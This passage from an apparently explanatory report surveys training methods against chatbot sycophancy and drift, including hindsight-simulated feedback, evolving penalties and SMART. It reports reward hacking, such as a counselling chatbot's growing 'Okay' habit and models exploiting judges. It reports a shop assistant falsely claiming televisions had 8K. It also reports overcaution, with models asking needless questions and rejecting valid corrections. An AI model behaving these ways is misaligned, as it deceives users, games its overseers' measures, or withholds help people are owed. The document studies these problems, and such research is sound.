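The researchers measured task success by comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. The length penalty rose with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. They used another language model to rate how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning and DPO to produce replies with higher rewards.

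In one test, the user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for, and the final program was wrong. The trained model first asked which options the user wanted, then wrote a program that passed every test. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the original model's higher because it seemed more complete, but the reward that accounted for later turns gave the trained model's question a higher score.

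The researchers also trained a version with the same three terms but no simulated future. It did worse, so looking ahead evidently helped. The improvements in task success were modest in absolute terms. The model trained with simulated futures passed 13% of programming tasks, compared with 11% for a version that had only been instructed to ask questions. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%.

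In a study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the models over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the trained model rose. One person who used the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

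The chatbot is rewarded for engagement, the measure that pulls feeds away from users' requests, but a length penalty discourages it from dragging out the conversation, and people did finish sooner. The penalty stops growing once it reaches 1, so extra text beyond that point adds no further penalty. Judged interactivity also improved much more than task success. On documents, it rose from 0.62 to 0.92, while similarity to the reference text rose only from 35.0 to 36.8 out of 100. Some of the interactivity gain could come from the model learning what the judge scores highly, although the participants also found it more engaging.

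### Judging advice after seeing its consequences

A reply can also look good until the user acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had raters judge a chatbot's advice only after seeing its consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and this method is one way to reward it.

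In the researchers' main test, a chatbot acted as a shop assistant. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example, and have to choose between three televisions whose features only the chatbot could see. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. They trained another on ratings given after a simulation had shown the rater whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. A language model played the customers and raters while both chatbots were trained.

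A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, though none did. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none had it. As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose, but the real value of their choices fell.

The chatbot could still game this method by influencing the simulated outcome. A glowing description of the television may lead a rater to expect a good purchase, and it might also skew the prediction of a simulator given the same text. Liang and colleagues therefore keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. The simulation may still be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve the result by describing the television more favourably.

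The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who were given a requirement and chose whether to buy a product. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying one that met the requirement scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
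| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only a thumbs-up at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots. The study is unusually relevant to drift because it measures success against a requirement the user had stated. But its conversations had at most two rounds of questions, with replies written in advance, and people could learn at once whether the television had the right feature. By contrast, the coffee van's owner might not find out whether the plan needed a repair fund until the engine failed a year later, and a simulation of that year could easily be wrong.

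The effect on sycophancy in a separate benchmark was much smaller. The original model scored 0.685 (lower is better), the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight 0.667. The researchers trained these models only on shopping conversations, so some transfer is encouraging, but the method has not solved sycophancy in general.

### Longer training does not fix a poor reward

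These results might suggest that models drift because they are trained on too short a stretch of conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer training conversations prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns higher scores without giving better answers.

Researchers trained a counselling chatbot with a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. They checked it independently with MindEval, in which a language model plays 50 patients for ten turns each and a judge scores the counselling from 1 to 6. When the chatbot was trained on single replies, its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 near the end of training, although its reward kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

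The researchers then trained the chatbot on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model's input now included the earlier replies, so it could in principle have given a repeated "Okay" a lower score. As before, however, the reward kept rising while the quality of the counselling improved at first and then fell.

This doesn't contradict *CollabLLM*, because the rewards were different. Baldo and colleagues averaged the reward model's scores for each reply, while Wu and colleagues compared the finished work with a reference solution. Extending the conversation gives a model more chances to earn a flawed reward but doesn't correct the reward's flaws. Anyone training a chatbot to review business plans would face this problem, because a good review has no reference solution.

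Baldo and colleagues' own remedy is to update the penalties during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add at most one new penalty each time, which another model then checks for in every reply:

new reward = original reward − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

If a reply scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties, its reward falls to 0.4, which is lower than that of a reply that scores 0.9 and triggers none. The system drops a penalty once no reply in the sample triggers it.

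The counselling run produced 20 penalties, including one for asking several questions in a single reply and one for telling patients they had reached an insight before they had said so. With the evolving penalties, the chatbot averaged 3.84 near the end of training, and quality also held up in the run with longer conversations. The model that proposed the penalties also judged MindEval in the main results, but the gains were similar or larger with two other judges.

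Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model by retraining it on about 15,000 comparisons that showed the bad habits. The chatbot then learned to exploit it in mostly different ways, and counselling quality fell again. A fixed list of corrections may therefore soon stop working. But evolving penalties can catch a habit only after it appears in several replies.

The experiment measured counselling quality, not sycophancy or how well the chatbot kept to a request. The same system could check for replies that drop an objection after the user merely repeats themselves. The penalty-writing model would have to follow the argument well enough to tell repetition from new evidence, which is harder than detecting that every reply starts with "Okay".

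### Whether the gains last in long conversations

Most of the tests were short, and few involved real people.

| Objective | Length of the test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe penalty | One reply | Feedback on poems depended less on the user's opinion |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | One question, or five scripted turns | Sycophancy score fell from 23% to 4% on one model; Turn of Flip rose on all five |
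| Reward from simulated later turns | At least eight turns with real people | Satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time fell by 10.4% |
| Hindsight feedback | Up to two rounds of questions with real people | Share regretting their choice was 23%, compared with 64% |
| Evolving penalties | Ten turns with simulated patients | Counselling score near the end was 3.84, compared with 3.39 |

A good result over five turns may only mean that the model gives in later. Suppose training halves the chance that a model gives in at each turn, from 20% to 10%. The share of conversations in which it has not given in rises from 33% to 59% after five turns, but only from 0.4% to 7% after 25. Real models tend to give in at a slower rate as a conversation goes on, but Tang and colleagues still found failures accumulating up to turn 25 in every model they tested.

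Wu and colleagues' study is the closest to ordinary use, because real people worked on a document for about half an hour. It shows that people's ratings can improve over a conversation. But participants rated the document and their experience, and someone can be pleased with a document that is far from what they first asked for. To measure drift, the researchers could have recorded each person's initial request and had independent readers compare the early and final drafts with it.

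A longer test should also compare the new reward with goal reminders, which need no training. If restating the owner's request every few turns worked as well, developers could use it immediately with existing models.

### When resistance becomes stubbornness

Training a model never to change its answer is the surest way to stop it from giving in, but it would also make the model ignore evidence such as the coffee van owner's signed licence.

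In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in 1,000 cases where a model first answered wrongly. A user then suggested the correct answer but said they weren't sure. The table shows how often models accepted the correction.

| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
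| Prompt to think step by step, no extra training | 75% | 61% | 73% |
| Training on examples of disagreeing with false claims | 35% | 27% | 47% |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 48% | 36% | 50% |
| SMART, the researchers' method | 72% | 65% | 80% |

SMART rewards a model for reaching the correct answer and for how much each reasoning step reduces uncertainty about that answer. In tests, it made models much better at resisting false claims, while they still accepted most true ones. Mytsyk and colleagues rebuilt SMART for their own comparison and got a weaker result, with the sycophancy score falling only to 17%. Their version differed from the original in several ways, so this is not an exact replication.

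However, rejecting a hesitant user's suggestion isn't always stubborn. The user in this test offered no evidence, so the model could only tell that the suggestion was correct by reconsidering the question. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether it turns out to be right. They compared how often models adopted a suggested answer when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the cases, the suggestion corrected a mistake by the model.

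Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Much of Opus 5's resistance to users was a general reluctance to change its answer, which a test of sycophancy alone would miss while ranking it far ahead of Sonnet 5. Instructions to be less sycophantic also lowered deference to both users and trustworthy sources.

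Pulipaka and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model they tested accepted new evidence. Users in their study could present specific evidence, such as a verified message, while Shapira and colleagues mostly varied who was said to support an answer. Models may accept a document more readily than an expert's assertion.

Shapira and colleagues also question the idea that models agree in order to win approval. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. In open models, removing a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to reliable corrections. If both behaviours depend on the same weights, a reward that simply punishes agreement will probably make a model learn less from the conversation. But the researchers tested instructions and changes to finished models, not new training objectives,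 so a reward that measures both sycophancy and the response to reliable corrections might still separate them.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, 2026) introduces a reward with separate terms for resisting pressure, using the evidence provided, keeping a consistent position, avoiding unwarranted agreement and being factually correct. A model that ignores good evidence therefore loses reward even if it never gives in to pressure. Training with this reward reduced sycophancy in all five base models, by up to 17 points on a test that used a form of pressure absent from the training.

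A model can also overcorrect by asking needless questions. Wu and colleagues tested their trained model on questions that other researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. In the writing study, one participant complained that the model had asked them to repeat information they had already given.
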